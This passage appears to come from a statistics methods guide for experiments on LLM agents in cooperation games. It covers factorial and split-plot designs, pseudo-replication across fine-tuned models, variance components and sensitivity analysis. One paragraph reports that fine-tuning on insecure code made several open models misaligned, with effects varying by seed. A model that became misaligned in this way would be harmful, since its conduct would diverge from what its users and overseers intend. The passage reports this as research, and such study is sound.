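When alignment can change, the level the experimenter assigns is only the initial fidelity. Later fidelity depends partly on the game and the starting conditions. Suppose all agents begin with a fidelity of 0.9, which stays at 0.9 in a mild game and falls to 0.5 in a harsh one, and the outcome depends only on final fidelity. The game then explains all of the variance in outcomes if alignment is measured by initial fidelity, but alignment explains all of it if measured by final fidelity.

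Both calculations are correct. The game caused the difference by changing the agents, which is how Critch thinks competitive pressure does some of its harm. The main analysis should use initial fidelity, because the experimenter set it independently of the game. Later measurements of fidelity can then show how much of the game's effect comes from changes in alignment.

Those measurements should not disturb the run. Alisch and colleagues copied each agent's complete state at scheduled points and tested the copies outside the simulation. The original agents never received the questions, so the tests could not influence their later behavior.

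The experimenter can also repeat each cell with alignment held fixed, for example by stopping reinforcement learners from learning or blocking changes to a constitution. Any difference from the ordinary runs is due to alignment drift. Alignment is harder to hold fixed in language-model agents, because erasing their memory also stops them from rewarding or punishing past behaviour. The experimenter can instead replace each agent every round with a fresh copy that receives a plain record of earlier moves but none of the conversation. Even that record may change the copy's alignment somewhat, so its effect needs testing too.

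Swapping agents and worlds after a run can show whether the agents or their surroundings have changed. The experimenter saves the agents and the state of the world at the beginning and end of the run, then starts new runs from all four combinations of agents and world. If the final agents still behave badly in the original world, the change is in the agents. If the original agents behave badly as soon as they enter the final world, something in that world, such as a depleted resource or a hostile majority, is enough to explain it. An agent's memory could count as part of the agent or part of the world, so the experimenter has to decide beforehand which one to save it with.

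## Crossing the factors and deciding how many runs to make

After choosing levels for alignment, payoffs and starting conditions, the experimenter has to decide which combinations to run and how often to repeat them. For example, five alignment levels, four cost-benefit ratios and three initial mixes of behaviour give 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible combinations.

### Choosing which cells to run

The smallest design starts from one baseline cell and changes one factor at a time, which takes only 1 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 10 cells. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) recommends such sweeps as a first look at a system with many settings, but they miss interactions like the one in the earlier two-by-two example.

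Factorial experiments can also show that a benefit disappears when factors are combined. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, trained small language models with different combinations of five published improvements. Adding one of them, an attention gate, to the plain model reduced its prediction error by 0.019. The gate made no detectable difference when its effect was averaged over 16 combinations of the improvements.

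A full factorial design runs all 60 cells and can estimate every main effect and interaction, provided each cell has replicates. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) crossed settings in a sustainability game to make 96 combinations but, as a preliminary exploration, ran each only once. An odd result in one of those cells could be a real interaction or chance. Analysts sometimes estimate the noise in unreplicated designs from the spread of the estimated effects, assuming most true effects are zero. When Sengupta tried this, the estimate was about six times the noise measured by repeating runs, enough to hide several real effects.

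A fractional factorial design runs a selected part of the full set of cells. Three factors with two levels each, coded +1 and −1, make eight cells. A half-fraction keeps the four cells in which the three codes multiply to +1. The table uses the cooperation rates from the earlier two-by-two example and assumes that the start has no effect.

| Fidelity | Game | Start | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
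| High (+1) | Mild (+1) | Cooperative (+1) | 90% |
| High (+1) | Harsh (−1) | Hostile (−1) | 70% |
| Lower (−1) | Mild (+1) | Hostile (−1) | 80% |
| Lower (−1) | Harsh (−1) | Cooperative (+1) | 20% |

The estimates for fidelity (30 points) and the game (40 points) are correct. But cooperation averages 55% after a cooperative start and 75% after a hostile one, so a cooperative start seems to reduce cooperation by 20 points. That difference comes from the interaction between fidelity and the game. In these four cells, the code for the start always equals the product of the other two codes, so no analysis can separate the effect of the start from that interaction.

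This problem is called confounding or aliasing. As NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, part of a handbook from the US standards agency, explains, a half-fraction of three factors confounds every main effect with the interaction of the other two:

- fidelity with game × start
- the game with fidelity × start
- the start with fidelity × game.

The design works only if interactions are small. We can't assume that when testing whether alignment or game structure matters more, because the interaction is part of the answer. Running the other four cells lets us separate the two effects. In those cells, the same comparison gives the start an effect of +20. Averaging this with the −20 from the first four cells gives the start's true effect, which is zero, and half the difference between them gives the interaction.

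Extra replicates of the first four cells would not have separated the confounded effects. Sengupta ran every chosen combination twice and still could not separate them. But with five factors, a half-fraction confounds each main effect only with a four-way interaction, which is more likely to be negligible. Fractional designs are therefore useful for screening secondary settings, such as prompt wording, memory length and number of agents, while alignment, payoffs and starts stay fully crossed.

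Confounding can also happen by accident. In one phase of the survival simulation in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), the agents' upkeep rose while the number of resource nodes fell. The paper labels that phase as confounded and includes a later one in which only upkeep changed.

Latin hypercube sampling suits factors that can take any value. To choose 60 points, the experimenter divides each factor's range into 60 equal slices and places the points so that every slice of every factor contains exactly one. The experiment then covers 60 values of α, where the grid has five. But no two points share a level, so estimating an interaction means fitting a surface to them. The slicing rule also allows bad samples. Sixty points along the diagonal α = r would satisfy it and confound the two factors completely, so experimenters should generate many samples and keep one with low correlations.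 Sixty alignment levels cost little with a reward weight but a lot with separately fine-tuned models. (Designs for estimating Sobol indices use other sampling schemes.)

Any of these designs can miss a threshold. Suppose agents at one alignment level always help at r = 0.4 and never at r = 0.6. Testing the midpoint, then repeatedly testing the midpoint of whichever half contains the change, narrows the gap from 0.2 to about 0.006 in five steps. If the agents are noisy, each step needs several runs. The runs added by this search should not count fully towards the variance shares, because they would make ratios near the threshold seem more common than they are.

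### A budget of 3,600 runs

The full factorial is the best choice for the main experiment, since 60 cells are few enough to run in full. Suppose the experimenter fine-tunes three models independently for each of the five alignment levels, and each model plays 20 games in every combination of payoff ratio and start. The 15 models would each play 12 × 20 = 240 games, for a total of 3,600 runs, or 360,000 model replies if a game takes 100. Fine-tuning 15 small models, at the 20 to 75 minutes each mentioned earlier, would take 5 to 19 hours on one processor.

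The most faithful level also needs three trained models. These should be placebo models, each fine-tuned separately on good answers, because three copies of one untouched model would show no variation between models.

### Why 1,000 games can be one test

The experimenter trains three models per alignment level, even though one could play all 720 games, because every game a model plays is affected by the same accidents of its fine-tuning. A thousand games by one checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) measure that checkpoint precisely, but they are only one test of the alignment treatment. Counting them as 1,000 tests is called pseudo-replication, and it is the mistake most likely to ruin a study of this kind.

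Biologists know the problem well. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, give the rule "sample size is where you randomise". Weighing the brains of one male and one female mouse five times each gives ten numbers but almost no information about sex differences. They also examined 200 studies that treated parent animals and measured the offspring, which is much like fine-tuning a model and measuring its games. Only 22% counted the right units, 46% had pseudo-replication, and the rest gave too little information to tell.

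Fine-tuned models differ from one training run to the next. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two random seeds. Two models became significantly misaligned with both seeds, and three more with only one. Counting significant results exaggerates the differences between seeds, but the size of the effect varied too. Llama 3.1 70B's alignment score fell by 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and by 2.06 with the other. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that changing only the fine-tuning seed caused about twice as much variation as the sampling error researchers usually report. Since Rao and colleagues found emergent misalignment highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data, each model should also get its own random sample of training examples.

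A formula shows what extra games can and can't do. Suppose the average cooperation rates of models trained for the same level have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and repeated games by one model have a standard deviation of 30. With M models playing G games each, the standard error of the level's average is

√(10²/M + 30²/(MG)).

The table applies this to 720 games at one alignment level.

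| Models | Games per model | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 240 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 120 | 4.2 |
| 12 | 60 | 3.1 |

Treating the games as independent would give an estimated error of 1.1 to 1.2 in every row. In the first row, the true error would stay at or above 10 no matter how many games were added.

The best number of games per model, G, depends on how much of the budget training uses. If training one model uses as much of the budget as k games, the most precise design for a fixed budget has G = (30/10)√k, which is 30 games per model when k = 100. Playing 240 games per model would be best only if training one model used as much as 6,400 games. For estimating the effect of alignment, six models per level with ten replicates in each cell would therefore usually be a better use of 3,600 runs.

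Krishnamachari gives a rule for the number of replicates needed to detect a difference Δ 80% of the time. For two independent groups, it becomes about 16(s/Δ)² per group, where s is the standard deviation between replicates. Here the replicates are models and s is about 10 points, so the rule gives about four models per level for a 20-point gap between two levels and 16 for a 10-point gap. The rule slightly underestimates the number needed for groups this small, so detecting these gaps takes about five and 17 models per level, respectively.

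Showing that alignment makes no practical difference can take more runs. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, re-examined a comparison of two training methods that used two runs per method. The comparison had about a 3% chance of showing that the methods were equivalent within the chosen margin. An 80% chance would have required 12 runs per method, even if the methods were identical. They recommend estimating the variance from a pilot and planning for the upper end of its confidence interval, because planning for the estimate itself often leads to too few runs.

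### The split-plot structure

A split-plot design assigns one factor to large units and another to smaller units within them. The name comes from farming. *AgroDesign* (2026) gives the example of assigning irrigation to whole plots and crop variety to parts of each plot. Here the whole plots are models, which are each assigned an alignment level, and the subplots are games, which are each assigned a payoff ratio and a start.

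Each factor needs its own noise estimate. The table shows the right comparison for each effect in the 3,600-run budget. Degrees of freedom are the number of independent pieces of information used to estimate the noise.

| Effect | Compare it with | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Differences between models trained for the same level | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Payoff ratio, and its interaction with alignment | How much the ratio's effect differs between those models | 3 × 10 = 30 |
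| Start, and its interaction with alignment | How much the start's effect differs between those models | 2 × 10 = 20 |
| Payoff × start, and the three-way interaction | How much the payoff × start interaction differs between those models | 6 × 10 = 60 |

An analysis that mistakenly tests alignment against the variation among repeated games by the same model in the same cell would use 3,420 degrees of freedom instead of 10. NIST's *How can I account for nested variation (restricted randomization)?* gives an example in which an engineer plates 16 copper strips but changes the concentration of the solution only after every fourth strip. The 16 strips therefore provide only four units for testing concentration, and one degree of freedom for estimating the noise in that test.

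The structure also makes the effect of payoffs easier to estimate than the effect of alignment. Every model plays at every payoff ratio, so differences between models cancel out when payoff ratios are compared, but alignment has to be compared across models. The payoff effect could therefore be statistically significant when the alignment effect is not, even if the alignment effect is larger. Researchers should compare effect sizes and their confidence intervals instead of p-values.

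Having only three models per level also limits some tests. An exact permutation test measures how often randomly reshuffling the labels would produce a difference at least as large as the real one. When comparing two levels, there are 20 ways to assign six models, three to each level. At least two of those assignments always produce a difference that large, so the p-value can't fall below 0.10. With four models per level, it can reach 0.03. A test for a trend across all five levels isn't limited this way, because there are 168 million ways to assign 15 models to five groups of three.

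Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, met the 0.10 limit in one of their checks. In their main experiment, eight copies of a model talked for 30 rounds, and their answers to an unrelated personality test changed more than those of copies that had not interacted. Copies that wrote the same amount alone changed about three-quarters as much, so much of the shift may come from generating text. But agents in one group share a history, so eight agents in one game count as one replicate.

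The number of independent units depends on how the levels of alignment are produced. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats checkpoints from one training run as repeated measurements of that run. If three fine-tuning runs each supply five checkpoints or adapter strengths, the experimenter has 15 models but only three independent series. The levels should be compared within each series, which leaves (5 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 8 degrees of freedom for estimating noise.

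An experimenter can assign prompts to each game separately, but 1,000 games with one "prosocial" prompt still test only that wording. Lazic and colleagues similarly point out that comparing one outbred strain of mice with one inbred strain can't show that outbred mice in general are smarter, however many mice are tested. Drawing conclusions about prosocial prompts in general requires several wordings.

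### Sharing random events across cells

Comparisons become more precise if every cell faces the same luck. The variance of the difference between two outcomes is

Var(Y₁ − Y₀) = Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2Cov(Y₁, Y₀).

If outcomes in two cells each have a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between independent runs, one from each cell, has a variance of 1,800. A correlation of 0.6 between paired runs reduces that variance to 720, so the experimenter needs 60% fewer runs for the same precision.

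*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) explains why reusing a seed often fails to give two runs the same random events. A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, so one extra draw shifts every later event to a different number. In the paper's example, a vaccine that protects nobody still changes a simulated epidemic, because the program draws a number to check whether the vaccine worked. Adding a fine to a game would also change later events if the program drew a number to decide whether a defector was caught.

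Their remedy is to calculate each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "agent 3's partner in round 7". Experimenters can test this by adding a fine of zero to a simulation with scripted agents, which should leave every result exactly the same. With language-model agents, shared random numbers can keep the pairings and the length of the game the same across runs, but conversations will diverge once the prompts differ.

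Sharing seeds does not reduce differences between trained models. It also lets one unusual seed affect all 60 cells, so the analysis should compare cells within each seed. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) did this with 30 training seeds shared by every model design it tested.

### When outcomes have two peaks

When some runs in a cell end in near-total cooperation and others in collapse, the result to report is the share of runs that end each way. If the runs split evenly, the 95% margin of error on that share is about 22 percentage points with 20 runs and about 10 with 100.

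A small pilot can miss the second peak. If 10% of runs collapse, a pilot of five runs will contain no collapses 59% of the time, and the cell will seem to vary little and need few replicates. With 20 runs, the chance of seeing no collapses is 12%, and reducing it below 5% takes 29 runs. A sensible plan is to make 20 runs in every cell, then add more in cells where both endings appear, while giving each cell equal weight in the analysis.

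The experimenter should also check whether the endings differ by model. If one model always cooperates and another trained for the same alignment level never does, running more games with these models will not help, and the experiment needs more models.

### Choosing the outcome

Whether alignment or the game matters more can depend on what the experimenter measures. The table uses the same cooperation rates as before, now in a donation game where the player who is helped gains 10 points and the helper loses 2 in the mild game or 8 in the harsh one. The figures in the last column are invented, on the assumption that less faithful agents sometimes exploit one player until it runs out of points.

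| | Helping rate | Net gain per chance to help | Runs in which an agent goes broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| High fidelity, mild game | 90% | 7.2 | 0% |
| High fidelity, harsh game | 70% | 1.4 | 1% |
| Lower fidelity, mild game | 80% | 6.4 | 10% |
| Lower fidelity, harsh game | 20% | 0.4 | 14% |
| **Effect of alignment** | 30 points | 0.9 | 11.5 points |
| **Effect of the game** | 40 points | 5.9 | 2.5 points |

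The game matters slightly more for cooperation and far more for welfare, but alignment matters more for the worst case. Average cooperation is therefore a poor guide for someone worried about rare disasters. But estimating how often rare outcomes happen takes many more runs. If nobody goes broke in the 60 runs of one cell, the true rate of bankruptcy could still be about 5%.

In real experiments, the conclusion can depend on which outcome is measured. Two runs of the survival simulation had the same upkeep and number of resource nodes, but one had 37 trades, 58 attacks and nine survivors, while the other had 4 trades, 10 attacks and seven survivors. The first looks more cooperative if you count trades and less so if you count attacks. Zheng and colleagues used three tests to look for effects of interaction beyond the topic discussed. The personality test met their criteria in both scenarios,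 but the conformity and consistency tests did so in only one. They made the personality test their main outcome without registering that choice in advance.

### What to fix in advance

Krishnamachari recommends choosing one primary outcome before the experiment and reporting the secondary ones however they turn out. The comparisons should also be chosen beforehand. Sixty cells form 1,770 pairs, and testing them all at the 5% level would produce about 89 false positives if no factor had any effect. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends naming a few main comparisons and correcting for their number. In this experiment, those could be the effect of alignment, the effect of payoffs, and the interaction between the two. If the researchers might want to conclude that a factor makes no difference, they should also state the largest difference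 they would call negligible.

The plan should also include rules for failed runs. An experimenter might exclude a run because a server crashed, but never because its agents emptied the lake. If agents often produce unreadable moves, the experimenter should report how often. An experimenter who keeps training models until three per level pass the alignment check will get unusually similar models and underestimate how much the results of fine-tuning vary.

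The runs should be in random order, with the exact model version recorded for each. Companies sometimes update hosted models during a study, and if all the harsh games come last, an update will look like an effect of the game. In one of Zheng and colleagues' supplementary comparisons, the DeepSeek runs with and without interaction used different model identifiers, and nobody had recorded the exact versions. Some of the difference between those runs could come from the model instead of the interaction.

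## Splitting the variance in a crossed experiment

Analysis of variance can calculate the shares in the earlier two-by-two example from noisy runs instead of exact cell averages, but the results depend on how it handles the noise.

### Sums of squares and effect sizes

Suppose the four cooperation rates in that example (90%, 70%, 80% and 20%) are each the average of ten runs. A sum of squares adds one squared distance per run. The two fidelity averages are each 15 points from the overall mean, so alignment's sum of squares over the 40 runs is 40 × 15² = 9,000. The same calculation gives 40 × 20² = 16,000 for the game and 40 × 10² = 4,000 for the interaction.

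The error sum of squares adds up the squared distance of each run from the average of its own cell. If the runs in each cell have a standard deviation of 30 points, their variance is 900. Estimating the four cell averages uses up four of the 40 degrees of freedom, so the error sum of squares is 36 × 900 = 32,400. The total sum of squares is 61,400.

Eta-squared (η²) is an effect's sum of squares divided by the total sum of squares. It is the variance share used so far, except that the total now includes the noise between runs. This lowers alignment's share from 31% to 15% and the game's from 55% to 26%.

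Eta-squared tends to overestimate the true effect. As Kroes and Finley (2023) explain in *Demystifying Omega Squared*, group averages differ a little by chance even when a factor does nothing, and eta-squared counts those differences as part of the effect. Omega-squared subtracts an estimate of them:

ω² = df × (MS_effect − MS_error) / (SS_total + MS_error).

SS is a sum of squares, df is the effect's degrees of freedom, and MS, the mean square, is SS divided by df. For alignment, this gives (9,000 − 900)/(61,400 + 900), or 13%. The correction is larger if the same four averages come from only two runs each:

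| | Cell averages only | η², 10 runs | ω², 10 runs | η², 2 runs | ω², 2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 31% | 15% | 13% | 19% | 9% |
| Game | 55% | 26% | 24% | 34% | 22% |
| Interaction | 14% | 7% | 5% | 9% | 0% |

The zero in the last column is an estimate of −1%, which analysts usually round up to zero. Two runs per cell are too few to detect this interaction, so it may still exist.

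Many papers report partial eta-squared, which divides an effect's sum of squares by itself plus the error sum of squares and ignores the other factors. With ten runs per cell, it gives 22%, 33% and 11%, which are not shares of one total. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* recommends ordinary eta-squared for comparing effects within a study but not between studies. If an experimenter adds a third factor with a large effect, alignment's eta-squared falls even though the effect of alignment has not changed.

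A factor's share of the variance can be computed from cell averages, which shows how much it moves the average outcome, or from single runs, which shows how well it predicts one encounter. Either can be useful, but researchers should state which they report. With only one run per cell, noise between runs inflates the other shares. This noise can be large. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that 34% of the variance in how much models produced came from repeating the same prompt with the same model, while the choice of prompt explained only 4%.

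### Fixed and random factors

A factor is fixed if the conclusions concern only the levels in the experiment, and random if those levels are a sample from a larger set. Gelman (2005), in *Analysis of variance*, describes this as a difference between inferences about existing levels and inferences about new ones. The payoff ratios in the 3,600-run design are fixed. The three models trained for each alignment level are random, because the conclusions are meant to apply to other models trained the same way.

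*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) recommends treating off-the-shelf language models as a random factor when the researcher wants to draw conclusions about competent language models in general, and as a fixed factor when the researcher wants to know only about a specific set. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds that averaging over more prompts and repetitions reduces the noise they introduce, but the effect of a fixed choice of model remains until researchers also average over models.

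For a random factor, the usual measure is its variance component, which is the variance of its effects across all the levels that the experimenter could have sampled. If each level has R runs, the factor's mean square is on average R times this component plus the error variance. Rearranging gives the estimate

σ² = (MS_factor − MS_error)/R.

### Reward functions and training seeds

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used this formula in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* to find out why reinforcement learners succeed or fail when a language model writes their rewards. For each of four tasks, they trained agents with every combination of five generated reward functions and five training seeds. In one task, DoorKey, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

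Suppose the mean squares for DoorKey were 12,100 for reward functions, 80 for seeds and 100 for the residual. These figures are invented, but they reproduce the published shares. Each reward function has five runs, so the reward-function component is (12,100 − 100)/5 = 2,400. The seed component is (80 − 100)/5 = −4. A variance can't be negative, so Wang and colleagues set such estimates to zero. The reward function's share is then 2,400/2,500 = 96%, and the residual's is 4%.

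| Task | Reward function (95% interval) | Seed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (grid world) | 96% (66–100) | 0% (0–13) | 4% (0–26) |
| KeyCorridor (grid world) | 50% (0–90) | 0% (0–51) | 50% (6–94) |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 19% (0–70) | 23% (0–100) | 57% (0–85) |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 7% (0–63) | 30% (0–81) | 63% (13–93) |

Only the DoorKey result clearly ranks one factor above the other. In the other tasks, the intervals allow almost any order. With one run in each cell, the residual mixes the interaction with any other randomness, so this design can't show whether half the variance in KeyCorridor comes from reward functions that work with some seeds and not others.

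The intervals are wide mostly because each factor has only five levels. As Gelman notes in *Rejoinder to "Analysis of variance"*, the variance across new levels is inherently hard to estimate from so few. If the effects follow a normal distribution and the experimenter measures all five perfectly, the 95% interval for their variance still runs from about 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate.

Wang and colleagues had also tried varying the seed with one reward function, then varying the reward function with one seed. The variance from seeds was 276% of the total on Reacher and 440% on Hopper. Training can be far more variable under one reward function than it is on average, so variances measured while holding the other factor at a single level are not shares of the total variance. The crossed design avoids this problem by varying both factors together.

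### Ten versions of the same game

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* has a much larger crossed design. Two copies of a language model played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which they were supposed to keep their penalties low. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator 10. The researchers multiplied all four penalties by a factor λ, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000.

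The experiment crossed five models, ten values of λ, five prompt languages and four pairings of personas. Ten replicates of each combination gave 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions. Each persona was one line telling the agent that it was cooperative or selfish, and neither player saw the other's.

As noted earlier, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number should affect neither selfish nor altruistic agents. λ multiplies both sides of any comparison between moves, and it cancels out of the thresholds for α, which are ratios of payoff differences. The predicted effect is exactly zero, which is rare in behavioural experiments. Yet every model's cooperation rate changed:

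| Model | Lowest | Highest | Range in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | 8.1 (6.2–13.5) |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | 9.5 (6.8–15.8) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | 19.0 (16.5–24.0) |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | 24.3 (20.0–29.0) |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | 63.6 (58.8–68.6) |

The highest of ten noisy averages always exceeds the lowest, so an interval above zero for the difference is not evidence that λ has an effect. The researchers instead shuffled the λ labels among games 2,000 times. The shuffled data almost never produced ranges as large as the real ones (p = 0.0025 for Claude and 0.0005 for the others).

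Much of the change in cooperation came at small payoffs. Grok cooperated 27% of the time at λ = 0.01, 44% at 0.1 and 82% at 0.25. Between λ = 1 and λ = 10, no model's cooperation rate in the larger experiment changed by more than 7 percentage points. This may explain why *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found no qualitative effect from multiplying prisoner's dilemma payoffs by 3 or 10.

The cause is unknown. Language models may process small decimals differently from whole numbers, or the fixed text of the prompt may matter more when the numbers are small. Number format alone doesn't seem to explain the effect, at least for Gemini. Writing the same payoffs with three decimal places instead of two changed its cooperation by about 1 point, while raising λ from 0.1 to 1 in the same format changed it by 10. The effect doesn't look much like human behaviour. People respond modestly to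 higher stakes, and mainly when the stakes are large relative to their income.

### The variance table

The researchers averaged the 40 games for each combination of model, language and λ, then ran an analysis of variance on the 250 averages. The last column below shows each source's share of the variance in single decisions, calculated from the researchers' sums of squares.

| Source | Degrees of freedom | Share of cell averages | Share of single decisions |
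|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4 | 45.4% | 7.9% |
| Language | 4 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Payoff scale | 9 | 5.8% | 1.0% |
| Model × language | 16 | 17.0% | 2.9% |
| Model × scale | 36 | 17.9% | 3.1% |
| Language × scale | 36 | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Residual | 144 | 8.7% | 1.5% |
| Within cells | – | – | 82.6% |

The choice of model explains almost half the variance in average behaviour but only 8% of the variance in individual choices. The six-model version mentioned earlier adds a preview model and gives similar shares. The residual combines the three-way interaction with the noise left in the averages.

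As in the six-model version, payoff scale (λ) matters mostly through its interaction with the model, which accounts for three times as much variance as the main effect of λ. Most of that main effect comes from Grok. Without Grok, it falls to 0.9% of the variance and is no longer significant (p = 0.33), although each of the other four models still responds to λ. A separate test on individual games still found a pooled effect without Grok.

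Treating the models as random leads to much the same conclusion. The published test divides the mean square for payoff scale by the residual mean square, which gives a ratio of 10.6. To draw conclusions about new models, the test should instead divide by the mean square for model × scale, which measures how much the effect of scale differs between models. That ratio is only 1.3, below the value of about 2.15 needed for significance at the 5% level. These five models therefore provide little evidence that a sixth would respond to larger payoffs in any particular direction.

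The table also illustrates Gelman's warning that the row with the largest sum of squares need not have the largest variance component. Model × scale has a slightly larger share than model × language, but its variance component is smaller (0.0092 versus 0.0105) because it has 36 degrees of freedom instead of 16.

### An average that describes no model

Cooperation averaged over the five models varied by 15.4 points across the payoff scales, while the ranges for individual models averaged 24.9 points. The pooled range is smaller because the models moved in different directions. Six of the ten pairs of model curves were negatively correlated, including GPT and Qwen at −0.72. Running more games would make the pooled curve more precise, but it still wouldn't resemble any individual model's curve.

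The effect of the personas varied even more. The table shows how many percentage points more often agents cooperated when told they were cooperative than when told they were selfish.

| Model | λ of 0.1 or less | λ of 0.25 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |

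At small payoffs, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish. At larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini followed the instruction, GPT hardly responded to it, and Grok and Qwen still did the opposite. The researchers suggest that Grok and Qwen may have misinterpreted the story in the prompt, in which "cooperative" could mean helping either a partner in crime or the interrogator. The preview model cooperated at least 55 points more under the cooperative persona at every payoff scale.

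The variance table doesn't show the effect of persona, because each cell average combines all the personas. Qwen cooperated 7% of the time when told to be cooperative and 80% when told to be selfish, but the analysis used only the average of about 44%. Persona alone explains 54% of the variance in Qwen's individual decisions.

### What the table does not measure

Neither the 45.4% for model nor the earlier 44.8% is alignment's share, because nobody measured the models' objectives. The persona line is closer to an alignment treatment, but it would fail a manipulation check in most of these models. Qwen, for example, cooperates far more when given the selfish persona, so an experimenter who labelled the selfish agents "low fidelity" would conclude that misalignment increases its cooperation.

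All ten scales are the same game, so the 5.8% measures sensitivity to something agents should ignore, not the share of variance due to game structure. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* did change the incentives, by raising the benefit of cooperation to the other player while keeping its cost fixed. Its models were given a score for how similar the other player was to them, and when the benefit rose, they began cooperating at lower scores.

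Some of the differences between languages may come from contradictory wording rather than from language itself, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told agents to maximise their reward.

### Reading a variance table

1. **Look at the interactions first.** If they are as large as a factor's main effect, as with payoff scale, don't interpret the main effect alone.

2. **Plot the cells.** Draw a curve for each model or alignment level across the games. A variance share can't show that Grok's cooperation jumps between λ = 0.1 and 0.25, or that two models move in opposite directions. If the analysis averaged over another factor, such as persona, plot its levels separately too.

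3. **Don't rank main effects when the curves cross.** Suppose an experimenter had tested Claude only at λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.25, where the cooperative persona changed cooperation by −23 and +21 points. The average effect is about −1 point, so persona would rank near the bottom despite changing behaviour by more than 20 points in both games. In this case the experimenter should report the effect in each game. If the curves diverge without crossing, the main effect at least has the right direction, but its size still depends on the games chosen.

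4. **Put intervals on the shares.** The variance table above has none. Gelman's method multiplies each mean square by its degrees of freedom divided by a random draw from the matching chi-squared distribution, recalculates the components, and repeats this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. As a rough illustration, treating every factor as random but varying only the mean square for model gives model a share of anywhere from 17% to 88%. The 45.4% is a good description of these five models and a poor guide to the next five.

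5. **Remove the noise from interactions, then drop each level in turn.** *GENSTRAT* (2026) tested 12 models on 50 strategic games. The raw variance of the model-by-game interaction was 0.48, but 0.22 of that was noise. The remaining 0.26 was about a third of the variance between models (ratio 0.34, 95% interval 0.20 to 0.54). Without Llama 3.3 70B, the ratio rose to 0.65, with an interval from 0.14 to 1.31, so one model out of 12 largely determined how important the interaction seemed. Lewontin's objection that shares depend on the levels sampled applies to the choice of models as much as to the range of payoffs.

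## Global sensitivity analysis for many factors

A factorial table works well for three factors but soon becomes too large as more are added. Six factors with five levels each make 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. Global sensitivity analysis instead draws a random value for each factor from its range, runs the simulation, and repeats this many times.

Global sensitivity analysis suits experiments with more than about four factors, most of them numerical, especially if behaviour may change abruptly between the levels of a grid. The factors also have to be easy to set to any value. This rules out fine-tuning a separate model for each alignment level, because the standard design uses thousands of different levels.

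### The total effect

A factor's variance share leaves out its interactions. The total effect includes them:

T_i = E[Var(Y | X_~i)] / Var(Y),

where X_~i means every factor except i. To calculate it, hold all the other factors fixed, find how much the outcome still varies as factor i changes, and average that over the settings of the others.

A factor's total effect can be much larger than the share of variance it explains alone. When nearly faithful agents (α from 0.9 to 1) played donation games with the full range of r, alignment alone explained 2% of the variance. Its interaction with the game explained another 33%, so its total effect was 35%. Fixing a factor is justified only when its total effect is near zero, and a researcher who fixed α because of the 2% would also lose the interaction.

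Total effects can be calculated directly from the results of a full factorial experiment. For a factor with two equally common levels, the total effect is a quarter of the average squared change in the outcome when the factor switches levels, divided by the total variance. In the earlier two-by-two example, fidelity changed cooperation by 10 points in the mild game and 50 in the harsh one. The average square is 1,300, and a quarter of that is 325, or 45% of the total variance of 725. This is the sum of fidelity's main effect (31%) and the interaction (14%).

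### Two matrices and a swapped column

With continuous ranges, the usual procedure is:

1. Draw N random settings of the k factors and write them as the rows of a matrix A.
2. Draw another N settings for a second matrix, B.
3. For each factor, make a copy of A in which that factor's column comes from B.
4. Run the simulation once for every row of A, B and the k copies, which takes N(k + 2) runs.
5. Compare each row of A with the same row of factor i's copy. Only factor i differs, so half the average squared difference in outcome, divided by Var(Y), estimates the total effect.
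6. Compare each row of B with the same row of that copy. Only factor i is the same, so 1 minus the equivalent calculation estimates the variance share.

With six factors and N = 1,000, this takes 8,000 runs. If a game needs 100 model replies, that is 800,000 replies before any replicates.

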